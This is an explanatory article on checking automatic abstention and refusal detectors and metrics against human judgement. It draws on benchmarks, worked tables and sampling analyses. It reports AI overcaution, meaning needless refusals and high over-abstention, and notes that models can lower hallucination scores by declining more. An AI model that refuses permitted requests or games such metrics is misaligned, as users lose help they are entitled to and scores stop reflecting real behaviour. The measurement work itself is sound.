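# Checking automatic metrics of abstention and answerability against human judgement

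## What does it mean to measure whether a system rightly declines?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to reply to what a user types. Some questions have no good direct answer, because the fact may be unknown or the user may have left out a detail the answer depends on. A reliable system then holds back, for instance by replying that it does not know or by asking for the missing detail. Researchers call this abstention. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe abstention as a spectrum that includes "partial abstention", in which the system says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. Refusal is a narrower term for abstention in which the system declines to carry out a request, often for safety or policy reasons.

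Anyone who builds or buys such a system wants to know how often it abstains when it should and how often it does so needlessly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which produces too many replies to label by hand, so software labels them instead. A detector is any program that decides whether a reply abstains, and it can be as crude as a search for the words "I don't know". A judge is a detector that consists of a language model prompted with instructions and the reply. A metric is a number computed from the labels, such as the share of questions a system declined. Human judgement is the check on both detectors and metrics, because a detector can mislabel replies and a metric can reward the wrong behaviour even when every label is right.

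### Three labels

Kirichenko and colleagues open with an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone, a steroid, per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The dose would be 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog, so no single number answers the question as asked.

The *should-abstain label* belongs to the question, and here it is "yes". It depends on answerability, that is, whether the system has, or may use, the information that a proper answer needs. If the owner adds that the dog weighs 12 kg, the label becomes "no" and the right reply is 60 mg. Benchmark builders create such pairs deliberately. Kirichenko and colleagues took medical and mathematical questions, removed the patient's details or the set-up of the problem, and kept both versions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues,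 2026) uses two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic science. One version includes the right answer among the options. The other replaces it with another wrong answer, so the only correct choice is an option to abstain.

The *response label* records whether a reply abstains, regardless of whether it should. *Correctness* is separate and applies only when a reply gives an answer that someone can compare with a reference. For the 12 kg dog, "60 mg" is a correct answer, while "I'm not sure" is an unwanted abstention rather than an incorrect answer.

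Keeping the labels apart takes care. Kirichenko and colleagues use one judge for abstention and another for correctness, and they instruct the abstention judge to ignore accuracy. But their prompt also gives that judge the question's should-abstain label, with a warning that it may be noisy. If the judge relied on that label, it would count borderline replies as abstentions only on questions where the system should abstain, making the system look better than it is.

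### Five replies about the dog

The table shows which of five possible replies to the owner count as abstention under two published grading rules. The first is the rule for underspecified questions in *AbstentionBench*. The second comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall in which a single grading model marks each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

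| Reply to the owner | *AbstentionBench* rule | *AA-Omniscience* rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Give her 50 mg." | Not an abstention | Attempted |
| "About 50 mg if she weighs 10 kg or so, but check with your vet." | Probably an abstention | Attempted |
| "How much does she weigh?" | Abstention | Not attempted |
| "Multiply her weight in kilograms by 5 to get the dose in milligrams." | Unclear | Probably attempted |
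| "I can't give advice about medication." | Abstention | Not attempted |

The dose with a caveat is harder to classify than the confident dose or the request for the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude from abstention a single answer "without any disclaimers", and this one has a disclaimer. But it neither asks for clarification nor sets out several possibilities, which are the two forms of abstention they describe for such questions. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a close variant of the same prompt that adds "making assumptions" to the signs of abstention, so the reply would count as abstention there. Jackson and colleagues reserve "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, so under their rule the 50 mg counts as an answer. The owner of a 4 kg terrier might well treat it as an answer too, although the right dose for that dog is 20 mg.

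The formula is arguably the most helpful of the five replies, but it is the hardest to label yes or no. It gives no dose, so it fits the general definition of abstention in *AbstentionBench*, a response that refrains from answering directly. But it expresses no uncertainty, which the judge is instructed to treat as the mark of abstention.

The flat refusal is easy to detect but of little use. It would read the same if the owner had given the weight, so it scores well on the unanswerable version more or less by accident. Only the answerable version of the question shows that the system refuses either way.

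### The two-by-two table

Crossing the should-abstain label with the response label gives four cells, from which most abstention metrics are calculated. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, provides real counts. One of its systems uses a plain form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and a model, here Qwen3-14B, answers from the results. In a September 2026 run, the system was given 100 questions, ten of which could not be answered from the documents.

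| | System declined | System answered |
|---|---|---|
| Should abstain | 10 | 0 |
| Should answer | 18 | 72 |

*Abstention recall* is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the system abstained (10 of 10, or 100%). *Abstention precision* is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate (10 of 28, or 36%). The *over-abstention rate* is the share of answerable questions that it declined (18 of 90, or 20%). *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over medical records, pairs over-abstention with an "over-commitment rate", the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system gave a definite verdict (one minus abstention recall).

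Perfect recall is easy to achieve, since a program that declined every question would also score 10 out of 10, as the next table shows. The table adds the full *MARO* pipeline, a multi-stage system that ran on the same questions with the same model. The pipeline hedged on nine of the ten unanswerable questions, acknowledging a gap in the documents and then supplying related information, much like the dose with a caveat.

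| System | Recall | Precision | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval system | 10/10 | 10/28 | 18/90 |
| Always declines | 10/10 | 10/100 | 90/90 |
| Never declines | 0/10 | undefined | 0/90 |
| *MARO* pipeline, hedges count as abstention | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1/90 |
| *MARO* pipeline, hedges count as answers | 0/10 | undefined | 0/90 |

The last two rows describe the same 100 replies. One decision about hedges turns a nearly ideal abstainer into a system that looks as if it never abstains. (Ten questions are few, of course. Even the plain system's 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.)

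Plain accuracy does not solve this problem. It counts all questions equally, so it favours a system that never declines when unanswerable questions are rare. The program that never declines matches the should-abstain label on 90 questions out of 100, while the plain retrieval system matches it on only 82.

The gap between recall and over-abstention is more informative than recall alone. In the Arctic test, ChatGPT Astra (October 2026) abstained on 74.1% of questions with no right option, by far the highest figure among eight models, but it also abstained on 63.0% of questions that had one. Removing the right answer raised its abstention rate by only 11.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 5.05 points across the eight models. Most of Astra's high recall therefore reflects a general tendency to abstain. The gap for the plain retrieval system in *MARO* is 80 points, but on a much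 easier task. The system had to abstain when the answer was missing from a document collection, whereas the Arctic test used expert questions with the right answer removed from the options.

Published recall figures are comparable only if they use the same formula, and "recall" has at least three meanings in this literature. Suppose that 12 of the plain system's 72 answers were wrong. The same set of replies then gives three different figures. Recall as defined above stays at 100%. Wen and colleagues divide the appropriate abstentions by the sum of those abstentions and all wrong answers, including wrong answers to answerable questions. That gives 10 out of 22, or 45%. Wilcox and colleagues also use this version and point out that it differs from recall restricted to the unanswerable cases. One argument for it is that a model about to give a wrong answer would do better to abstain. *Twin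 Worlds* (2026) measures recall for answering rather than abstaining, as the share of answerable questions that the system answered correctly, which is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

### Reasons to abstain

The dog's missing weight is only one kind of reason. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into six scenarios:

- **Answer unknown:** no agreed answer exists, as with the host country of the 2050 Olympics.
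- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as George Orwell having written *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training, like the current audience score of a television series.
- **Subjective question:** the answer depends on personal viewpoint, as with the most innovative inventor alive.
- **Underspecified context:** the background lacks a detail that would settle the answer, as when a passage on a university's yearly events never mentions February and the question is about February.
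- **Underspecified intent:** the user's meaning is unclear, as in a question about when "we" last missed a basketball tournament.

The dog question fits best under underspecified context, though Kirichenko and colleagues describe the scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The scenarios leave out safety refusals, which Wen and colleagues include. They matter for measurement because abstention is worded differently in each. For example, "Orwell didn't write that" counts as an abstention under the *AbstentionBench* rules, but a phrase search for admissions of ignorance would miss it.

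### What people can check

Human judgement can be used to check the label of a response, the label of a question, or the score of a whole system. Agreement on one of these does not imply agreement on the others.

To validate response labels, researchers show people the replies the detector saw and ask whether each one abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for their judge, which matched the human labels 88% of the time. This tests the columns of the two-by-two table, which record whether a reply abstains, but not whether each question is in the right row.

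Validating the question labels means asking people whether a question has a proper answer, given what the system may use, and doesn't require any system's reply. For *MARO*, a professor of management information systems checked all 100 questions, and each unanswerable question has a note describing the search that failed to find an answer. *MARO* acknowledges that these notes cannot rule out every reading on which the question has an answer. No expert reviewed the Arctic questions, so an unknown number of Astra's apparent over-abstentions may be sound responses to flawed questions. Whether a question counts as answerable also depends on the material it is judged against. *MARO*'s labels refer to the whole document collection, but in 10 of the plain system's 18 needless refusals, the search had returned none of the passages marked as evidence for the answer. In those ten cases, the model was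 probably right to decline given the passages it had, and the search was at fault.

A score for a whole system also includes a judgement about how bad wrong answers are relative to right answers and abstentions. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divide by the number of questions and multiply by 100, so an abstention neither raises nor lowers the score. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among 36 models. They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect answers among all the questions a model failed to get fully right. A model can lower that rate by declining more often. In late 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the three lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 8%. Even perfect labels would not show whether people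 would prefer to use the systems that such scores favour, which is an empirical question. A wrong dose of a steroid surely does a dog owner more harm than a right one does good, but a score that weighs the two equally assumes otherwise.

A metric's agreement with people on single items can also differ from its agreement with them on rankings. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models choose the better of two chatbot replies in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted. The task was preference rather than abstention, but the lesson about validation still applies. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with the individual votes (0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), yet its ranking of nine systems was close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse on the votes, at 0.20, and much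 worse on the ranking, at 0.67. Errors tend to have little effect on a ranking unless they affect some systems more than others. For example, a detector that counts every hedge as an answer would not affect the plain retrieval system in *MARO*, which never hedged, but would cut the full pipeline's recall from nine out of ten to zero.

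## How do automatic methods detect that a response declines?

Automatic detectors search a response for set phrases, measure its similarity to known refusals, classify it with a model trained on labelled responses, or prompt a general-purpose language model to judge it. The choice of method can change the measured refusal rate a great deal. In one sample of 200 responses, discussed below, people counted 47% as refusals, while matching set phrases would have given 28.5%.

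### Phrase lists

The simplest detector needs only the response and a list of phrases that usually accompany a refusal. It labels the response an abstention if any of the phrases appears. This takes very little compute, and rerunning it years later gives the same labels.

The phrases on the list depend on the kind of abstention its builders wanted to detect. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has 31 phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, tested models on questions about long documents, so most of their phrases concern missing information. They drew on an earlier list and on their own reading of model responses. Some entries are fixed, like "unanswerable", "idk" and "not clear". The rest combine "not", an optional adverb from a set of four, and one of eight verbs, such as "mention" and "specify", in either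 of two forms. This gives 80 combinations, including "not mentioned" and "not explicitly stated". A single match anywhere turns the whole response into "unanswerable". It also discards any evidence the model cited, so a false match removes the response from the score for evidence quality too.

Two invented replies to the owner of the dog on prednisone show how such lists fail. Suppose the owner asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight, and the system replies, "Your vet will have her weight on file and can work this out in a minute." The reply gives no dose, and a human reader would call it an abstention, but the lists would miss it because it contains no stock phrase. If the owner does say that the dog weighs 12 kg, the system might reply, "I'm sorry to hear she's unwell. She needs 60 mg." This is a complete and correct answer, but the HarmBench list would label it a refusal because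 it starts with "I'm sorry".

The list from *Attribute or Abstain* would classify the second reply correctly because it doesn't treat apologies as a sign of refusal. But it would misclassify "The prescription does not specify a time of day, but the dose is 60 mg." Adding phrases to a list catches more refusals but usually produces more false matches.

### Similarity to known refusals

An embedding model converts a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. A detector built on one computes the cosine similarity between the response and each of a set of example refusals. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If the highest similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector counts the response as an abstention. Comparing a long response sentence by sentence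 often helps, because one "I can't say" has little effect on the vector for a whole page.

This approach handles paraphrase better. The embedding of "I have no way of knowing that" should be close to that of "I don't know", even though a phrase list containing only "I don't know" would miss it. But an embedding reflects a sentence's topic as well as its stance. "I can't tell you the right dose of prednisone" and "I can tell you the right dose of prednisone" differ by one contraction, and their vectors may well be close. The reply about the vet's files, by contrast, reads like ordinary advice and could easily fall below the threshold.

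The threshold is another weakness, because someone has to set it using labelled responses, and a value that works for one-line answers may not work for paragraphs. Neither of the comparisons below includes an embedding detector, so they don't show how one would rank.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples to distinguish responses that decline from those that don't. Its developers collect pairs of requests and responses, label each pair, and adjust a model's parameters until its output reproduces the labels. The trained classifier then takes a request and its response and assigns them a label.

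Two widely used refusal detectors are WildGuard, a safety model that labels refusals as well as harmful content, and the judge from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of safety refusals. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, describe the SORRY-Bench judge as a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human judgements of refusal. They chose it partly for its cost, because they had about 20,000 responses to label and would have had to pay for every call to a commercial model, whereas the judge runs on a single graphics processor.

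A classifier doesn't depend on exact wording, so it has a fair chance of classifying the vet reply correctly. But its definition of refusal comes from its training labels, so a user can't change it just by writing a new one. If those labels mostly concern harmful requests, it is unclear how the classifier will label a clarifying question or a corrected premise, both of which count as abstention in question answering.

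### Prompted judges

A prompted judge receives the question, the response and instructions, and returns a machine-readable label. In the yes/no form, which the *AbstentionBench* judge uses, the label indicates only whether the response abstains. Researchers can adapt the definition of abstention to their purpose by editing the prompt, without training a model.

Written rules can also cover cases that a phrase list cannot express. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions with no possible answer, such as dividing 84 by zero. They labelled responses with help from a language model, using a written rubric. Under the rubric, a response does not count as an abstention if it gives a concrete answer within roughly its first 120 characters and then adds an irrelevant caveat. One of their examples is an answer of 20 followed by the remark that indexing out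 of range raises an error. Such rules still need interpretation. When a second pass applied this one strictly to 37 responses provisionally labelled as changes in behaviour, it overturned ten of those labels.

The three-way form adds a reference answer to the input and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". (The *AA-Omniscience* grader is a four-way version.) For the 12 kg dog, "60 mg" is correct, "50 mg" is incorrect and "ask your vet" is not attempted. One call supplies both accuracy and the abstention rate, so this form is convenient for tests of factual recall.

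Using a single label for both correctness and abstention can hide hedging. "Probably 60 mg, but I'm not certain" will most likely count as correct, with no record of the hedge. This format also works poorly for unanswerable questions. If an owner asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight, there is no reference answer, so the grader has nothing to compare "50 mg" with. A benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions therefore needs either a yes/no judge or special instructions for the unanswerable ones.

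### Two comparisons on human labels

The most useful evidence comes from studies that compare several detectors with human labels on the same responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) does this with responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Three of the researchers independently marked whether each response was a refusal. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their labels 96.3% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.93) and phrase matching 90.0% (kappa 0.80).

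WildGuard made roughly 15 errors on the 401 responses, and the phrase list made roughly 40. But these responses are easier by construction, because they exclude the disputed ones. Over the full set, WildGuard's agreement with the majority vote drops to 89.5%. Together, the two results imply that it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed responses, which is below the half expected from random guessing.

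The disputed responses that Joad and colleagues give as examples are similar, and WildGuard labelled all three as refusals. One asks what kind of food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant. Another declines to give specific advice about bed bugs but offers general information, and a third objects to a question about why black olives are weaker than men. Joad and colleagues regard such cases as ambiguous rather than as systematic errors. Each case is ambiguous on its own, but a result well below one half still points to a consistent lean towards the "refusal" label.

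The agreement between individual annotators supports this reading:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | – | 89.7% | 95.3% |
| Annotator 2 | 89.7% | – | 89.7% |
| WildGuard | 88.0% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Phrase matching | 87.6% | 84.1% | 86.9% |

Annotators 1 and 3 mostly agreed and so usually formed the majority. WildGuard's labels are closest to those of annotator 2, who was outvoted more often. WildGuard is barely better than phrase matching when measured against annotator 1 alone, so its lead depends partly on which annotator's idea of a refusal is used. WildGuard may be right to label the restaurant and olive replies as refusals if the study concerns abstention in the broad sense, since asking for clarification and rejecting a premise both count. But in a study of excessive safety refusals, those labels would make a model that asks a sensible question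 look overcautious.

Quan and colleagues ran a harder test for phrase lists. They sampled 200 responses that 32 models gave to requests to design toxin proteins. Two annotators labelled each response, agreed on 90.5% of them and settled the rest by discussion, so the disputed responses stayed in the sample. The table converts the published rates into counts. Its last column shows the refusal rate each method would have reported for the sample.

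| Detector | Refusals found (of 94) | Compliant responses wrongly flagged (of 106) | Agreement with people | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 94 | 0 | – | 47% |
| HarmBench phrase list | 53 | 4 | 77.5% | 28.5% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 90.0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no prompt | 84 | 2 | 94.0% | 43% |

The phrase list found only 56.4% of the refusals. Most of the 41 it missed were worded indirectly and matched none of the 31 phrases, like the reply about the vet's files. Only four of the 57 responses it flagged were not refusals. Because it missed many more refusals than it wrongly flagged, the reported refusal rate is far too low.

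GPT-4o, which received instructions but no examples, did best overall. It agreed with the human labels on eight more of the 200 responses than the SORRY-Bench judge did, but another sample could easily show a smaller or larger lead. The judge missed seven refusals and wrongly labelled 13 other responses as refusals. These errors partly cancel, so its refusal rate is as close to the human figure as GPT-4o's despite its lower agreement.

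That cancellation is unlikely to hold for each model separately. If the judge wrongly flagged 12% of compliant responses for every model, it would have flagged more than 70 of the 631 responses from any model that always complied. In the full study, it flagged none for ten of the 32 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The false alarms must come mainly from other models, so they could distort comparisons between models even where the overall rate looks accurate.

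Phrase matching scored 90.0% on XSTest and 77.5% on the toxin requests, but these figures exaggerate the difference because the XSTest figure leaves out every disputed response. Against single annotators on the full XSTest set, phrase matching scored between 84% and 88%. The two studies also used different responses, and possibly different phrases, but phrase matching came last in both.

### An audit with four errors in 4,500

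Du and Hu report an audit that seems to contradict all this. Their phrase list made four recorded false detections in 4,500 records, an error rate of 0.09%. They were testing whether "steering", which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it writes, would turn answers into abstentions or abstentions into answers, and they used the list to detect these changes. The audit covered 500 records for each combination of three models and three datasets.

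Formulaic outputs explain part of the low figure. Every maths and code prompt began with "Answer concisely:", and many asked for a single value. A response that is just a number is unlikely to contain a misleading "cannot", and one that identifies a calculation as impossible tends to use one of a few words that Du and Hu had put on the list, such as "undefined". The 1,500 maths records contained no recorded false detections. Three of the four errors came from questions about Wikipedia passages, where ordinary prose makes an accidental match more likely.

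The design of the audit explains much of the rest. Each record was labelled as a flip (747 records), no flip (3,749) or a false detection (4). There was no label for abstentions that the list had missed, so the tally could not include them. The 0.09% figure is also a share of all the records, although only the 751 where the detector reported a flip could be false detections. As a share of those, the rate is 0.53%, which is still very low. A language model helped to label the records in batches and one of the researchers reviewed the uncertain cases, so the audit did not rest on independent human labels.

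Du and Hu later replaced the list with the rubric described above and applied it to the same outputs. For Mistral-7B on impossible code questions, 14 of the unsteered responses counted as abstentions under the list and 27 under the rubric. The list missed most responses that abstained by naming the error Python would raise, such as a TypeError. In the audit, this combination of model and dataset had contributed a single error in 500 records.

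The missed abstentions also changed a research finding. One experiment measured the share of abstaining responses that steering could turn into answers. Including the missed abstentions in the denominator lowered the measured effect for Mistral-7B on code from 71 to 44 percentage points.

False detections were also more common than the audit had suggested. The list had counted answers with an irrelevant caveat at the end as declining, along with gibberish that contained refusal vocabulary at high steering strengths. Steering also seemed to make models abstain on answerable questions, and Du and Hu revised ten estimates of this effect downwards, nine of them mainly because of mixed responses. The earlier review had presumably counted many such responses as genuine flips. The rubric's labels come from a similar process and are not a gold standard either, but they make it hard to treat the four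 errors as evidence that the list was accurate.

### When a cheap detector is enough

A phrase list works well when something, such as the prompt, has already narrowed the ways a system declines. For their two question-answering datasets, Buchmann and colleagues told models to write "unanswerable" if the document did not contain the answer, to answer in a phrase or a few words, and to leave out explanations. If a model follows those instructions, a phrase list has few ways to misclassify its responses.

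Training can have the same effect. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, a study of needless refusals, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models on a small dataset in which every response to a harmful request contained a standardised refusal. String matching is well suited to models that have learned one way to refuse, although Si and colleagues also used human evaluation.

Free-form responses from many developers' models meet neither condition. A list of refusal phrases also doesn't carry over from one subject to another. Du and Hu found that models faced with impossible maths and code questions almost never said "I cannot" or "I do not know", so a general list would have found almost nothing. Each list needs the wording used in its own application, and the easiest way to find that wording is to read a batch of responses first.

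Checking whether a list is good enough takes little time, but it requires reading responses the list did *not* flag. In the sample from Quan and colleagues, 41 of the 143 unflagged responses were refusals. A random selection of 20 unflagged responses would contain about six refusals, enough to reveal the problem. Someone who read only the 57 flagged responses would have found four mistakes and thought the list worked well.

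Running a phrase list before a judge can also save money. If Quan and colleagues had accepted the list's detections and sent only the remaining responses to GPT-4o, they would have avoided 57 of the 200 calls and added at most four false alarms. This works only where the list's detections are reliable, as they were for the toxin requests but not for Du and Hu's code answers. Since a classifier like the SORRY-Bench judge runs on one graphics processor, cost is rarely a good reason to use a phrase list alone to compare systems that decline in different words.

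## How are the human judgements collected?

A detector's measured accuracy depends on which responses people labelled, who those people were and what they did when they disagreed. *AbstentionBench* is a good example because Kirichenko and colleagues describe most of these details and print the judge's full prompt.

They took responses from two of the 20 models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, to prompts from the benchmark's general-domain datasets. A random draw might have contained few needless abstentions, so they stratified the sample, which means dividing the responses into groups and drawing some from each. The groups combined the should-abstain label with the label from a first-pass judge, which ran on the same small model as the final one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This produced 300 pairs of prompts and responses. (Three prompts for each of 16 datasets and two models would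 give only 96 pairs, so they presumably took up to three from each of the four groups.)

Three of the authors independently labelled each response as a full abstention, a partial abstention or not an abstention. They discussed any disagreements and settled on a consensus label. They then split the pairs at random into two halves, a validation set for improving the judge and a test set for measuring it. A prompt tuned on a set of responses tends to do better on those responses than on new ones, so a score from the validation set would be too high. Among other changes, Kirichenko and colleagues tried adding example responses to the prompt, which made no difference, and setting the judge's temperature to zero so that it always returns its most probable label, which they describe as crucial.

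| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Abstentions found (of 60) | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 46 | 2 |

Precision and recall here describe the judge, not the system under test. Precision is the share of the judge's detections that people also called abstentions, recall (sensitivity) is the share of human-labelled abstentions that the judge detected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last two columns are a reconstruction based on a test half with 60 abstentions and 90 other responses, counts that reproduce all twelve published figures.

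The three accuracies differ by at most two responses, but the judges make different kinds of errors. GPT-4o rarely mistakes an answer for an abstention but misses almost a quarter of the abstentions, so using it would have given an abstention rate of 32%, where people found 40%. The 8B judge mistakes answers for abstentions more often, which nearly offsets its misses, so its rate would have been 39%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 8B judge because it is cheap. That seems a reasonable choice for estimating an overall rate, as long as the errors also cancel within each model's responses.

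### What the 300 responses leave out

That condition is hard to check when the sample covers only two models. One of the main findings of *AbstentionBench* is that fine-tuning a model for reasoning lowers its abstention by 24% on average, but the sample includes neither of the models behind that figure, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. If the judge missed more abstentions in their responses than in those of ordinary models, part of the drop would be measurement error. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the 88% doesn't rule it out. The annotators also labelled no responses from the maths and science datasets, where Kirichenko and colleagues report that the same failures persist. Spreading the 300 pairs across all 20 models would have given 15 for each, too few for a precise accuracy per model but enough to reveal a judge that fails badly on one of them.

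The annotators also defined abstention for the benchmark, so they know the definition well and are unlikely to apply it carelessly. But this means the 88% only measures how well the judge applies their definition. Someone who had never read it might, for example, count a dose with a caveat as an answer. Giving outside annotators only the written instructions tests whether people who didn't write the definition can apply it.

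Annotators should not see the detector's label, which could sway them in unclear cases. They need little beyond the question and the response to label a response, but they need the document to judge whether a question was answerable from it. Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the should-abstain label but do not report whether their annotators saw it.

### The should-abstain label in the judge's prompt

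The published prompt warns that the label may be noisy and tells the judge to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers. Oddly, this instruction leaves out the response, which is what the judge has to classify.

Access to the label could raise the judge's agreement with the human annotators. Models usually abstain more often on questions that call for it, so a judge that relies on the label when a response is unclear will be right more often than wrong, without being any better at interpreting the response. If the annotators also saw the label, it may have biased them in the same direction, which would raise agreement further.

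The should-abstain label could also lower agreement, because a judge that relies too heavily on it will count a confident answer to an unanswerable question as an abstention and overlook a needless refusal of an answerable one. The benchmark is meant to count these two failures, and because of the stratification, both should be more common in the 300 pairs than in an ordinary set of responses. A judge that only copied the label would agree with people on about half of a sample balanced across the four groups, so an accuracy of 88% is fairly good evidence against wholesale copying, but a slight lean toward the label in unclear cases could easily go undetected.

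Kirichenko and colleagues report that most models' abstention precision is close to 1 on most datasets, but a judge that relied on the label would produce the same pattern. Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of AI tests, has its own version of their benchmark, with the same default judge. In a run of that version on a subset of about 2,100 questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an overall precision of only 0.542. Pooling the datasets can't explain the gap by itself, because pooled precision is a weighted average of the precision on each dataset. Llama 3.1 8B may be an exception, or the two versions may differ in some other way.

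Researchers could test the label's effect directly and with little effort by rerunning the judge on the same 300 pairs with the label correct, absent and reversed, and counting how many verdicts change. At temperature zero, changes in the verdicts would come almost entirely from the changed prompt. Researchers would also have to remove the reference answers, because the benchmark supplies these only for questions that the system should answer, so an empty field reveals the label. Comparing how well the judge agrees with the human labels under the published prompt and under the stripped one would then show whether the extra information helps or hurts. The comparison should treat answerable and unanswerable questions separately, since a lean towards "no" on the first and "yes" on the second could cancel out in the total.

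Kirichenko and colleagues released scores for each model rather than a label for each response, so outsiders who want to recheck the judge have to generate new responses.

### How the choice of responses changes the scores

Stratifying by the detector's own label is common because it guarantees enough abstentions to read, but it changes some of the figures. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses as abstentions. Of those, 900 really are abstentions, and so are 450 of the 9,000 unflagged responses. A team that labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses should find, on average, 90 abstentions in the first group and 5 in the second.

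| | All 10,000 responses | Sample of 200, taken at face value | Sample of 200, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 95% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |

The sample still gives a sound estimate of precision, because precision concerns only flagged responses and the team drew those at random from all the flagged ones. But it overstates sensitivity, which compares the abstentions in the two groups. The unflagged group was nine times the size of the flagged group, and sampling the two equally left out most of the missed abstentions. As a result, a detector that misses a third of all abstentions looks as if it misses one in twenty.

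Weighting each labelled response by the size of its group divided by the number sampled from it removes the bias. In this example, a flagged response represents 10 responses and an unflagged one represents 90. The five missed abstentions in the sample then represent 450, and sensitivity returns to 900 out of 1,350, or 67%. The estimate is still noisy, because it would have been 77% if the team had found three missed abstentions and 59% if it had found seven.

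Other sampling designs distort other figures. Taking equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions changes the proportion of abstentions in the sample, which changes precision. Sensitivity and specificity are unaffected only if the detector works equally well on both kinds of question, which is doubtful for a judge that receives the should-abstain label. Labelling only flagged responses measures only precision. Dropping the responses on which annotators disagreed, as in the XSTest comparison, makes every detector look better. A simple random sample avoids all of these problems, but if only 2% of responses are abstentions, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them.

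*AbstentionBench* stratified its sample on both labels and took similar numbers of responses from datasets of very different sizes, and Kirichenko and colleagues mention no weights. The figures in their table therefore describe how the judges performed on this particular mixture. They are useful for finding where a judge fails, but they are weaker evidence that 88% of the benchmark's labels are right. The sampling may also favour the 8B judge over GPT-4o. The 8B judge's misses are mostly among responses that its own first pass left unflagged, while GPT-4o's can be among flagged or unflagged responses. If unflagged responses are more common in the full benchmark than in the sample, reweighting would lower the 8B judge's recall by more than GPT-4o's and narrow its lead (0.83 against 0.77).

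### When people disagree

A study with two or more annotators per response has to combine their labels into one. A majority vote is simple and keeps the annotators independent, but it records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous decision. It also yields no label when three annotators each choose a different option.

Discussion works better when a disagreement comes from an oversight. An annotator who missed a disclaimer will usually change the label once a colleague points it out. But discussion can also let the most confident annotator decide, and the consensus label then looks as certain as any other, so the initial, independent labels are worth publishing. In the study of toxin requests, the two annotators agreed on 90.5% of responses before discussion, which is a useful comparison for GPT-4o's 94% agreement with their consensus. Kirichenko and colleagues give no such figure.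 A judge at 88% would be doing about as well as could be expected if their annotators initially agreed on 90% of responses, but clearly worse than a person if they agreed on 99%.

They also don't say how they converted the label "partial abstention" to a yes or a no, the only answers the judge can return. Their definition of abstention includes responses that answer only certain aspects of the prompt, so they probably counted partial abstentions as "yes". A decision like this can matter more than the choice of judge, as it did for the hedges in *MARO*.

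### Responses with two defensible labels

Some disagreements between raters persist because both labels are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects validation and distinguishes two ways of asking for a rating. In *forced choice*, the rater picks exactly one option, while in *response-set* rating, the rater picks every option that seems reasonable.

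Imagine 100 hedged doses of prednisone that people and two judges label in both ways:

| | Forced to pick one label | Free to pick every reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not an abstention | Both |
| Judge A | Abstention | Both |
| Judge B | Not an abstention | Not an abstention |

The usual validation compares forced choices, so judge B scores 100% and judge A scores zero. Yet A's response sets match the human raters' exactly, because both mark both labels as acceptable and differ only in which one they pick when forced to choose. If a company wants to count every response that most people would accept as an abstention, A finds all 100 and B finds none.

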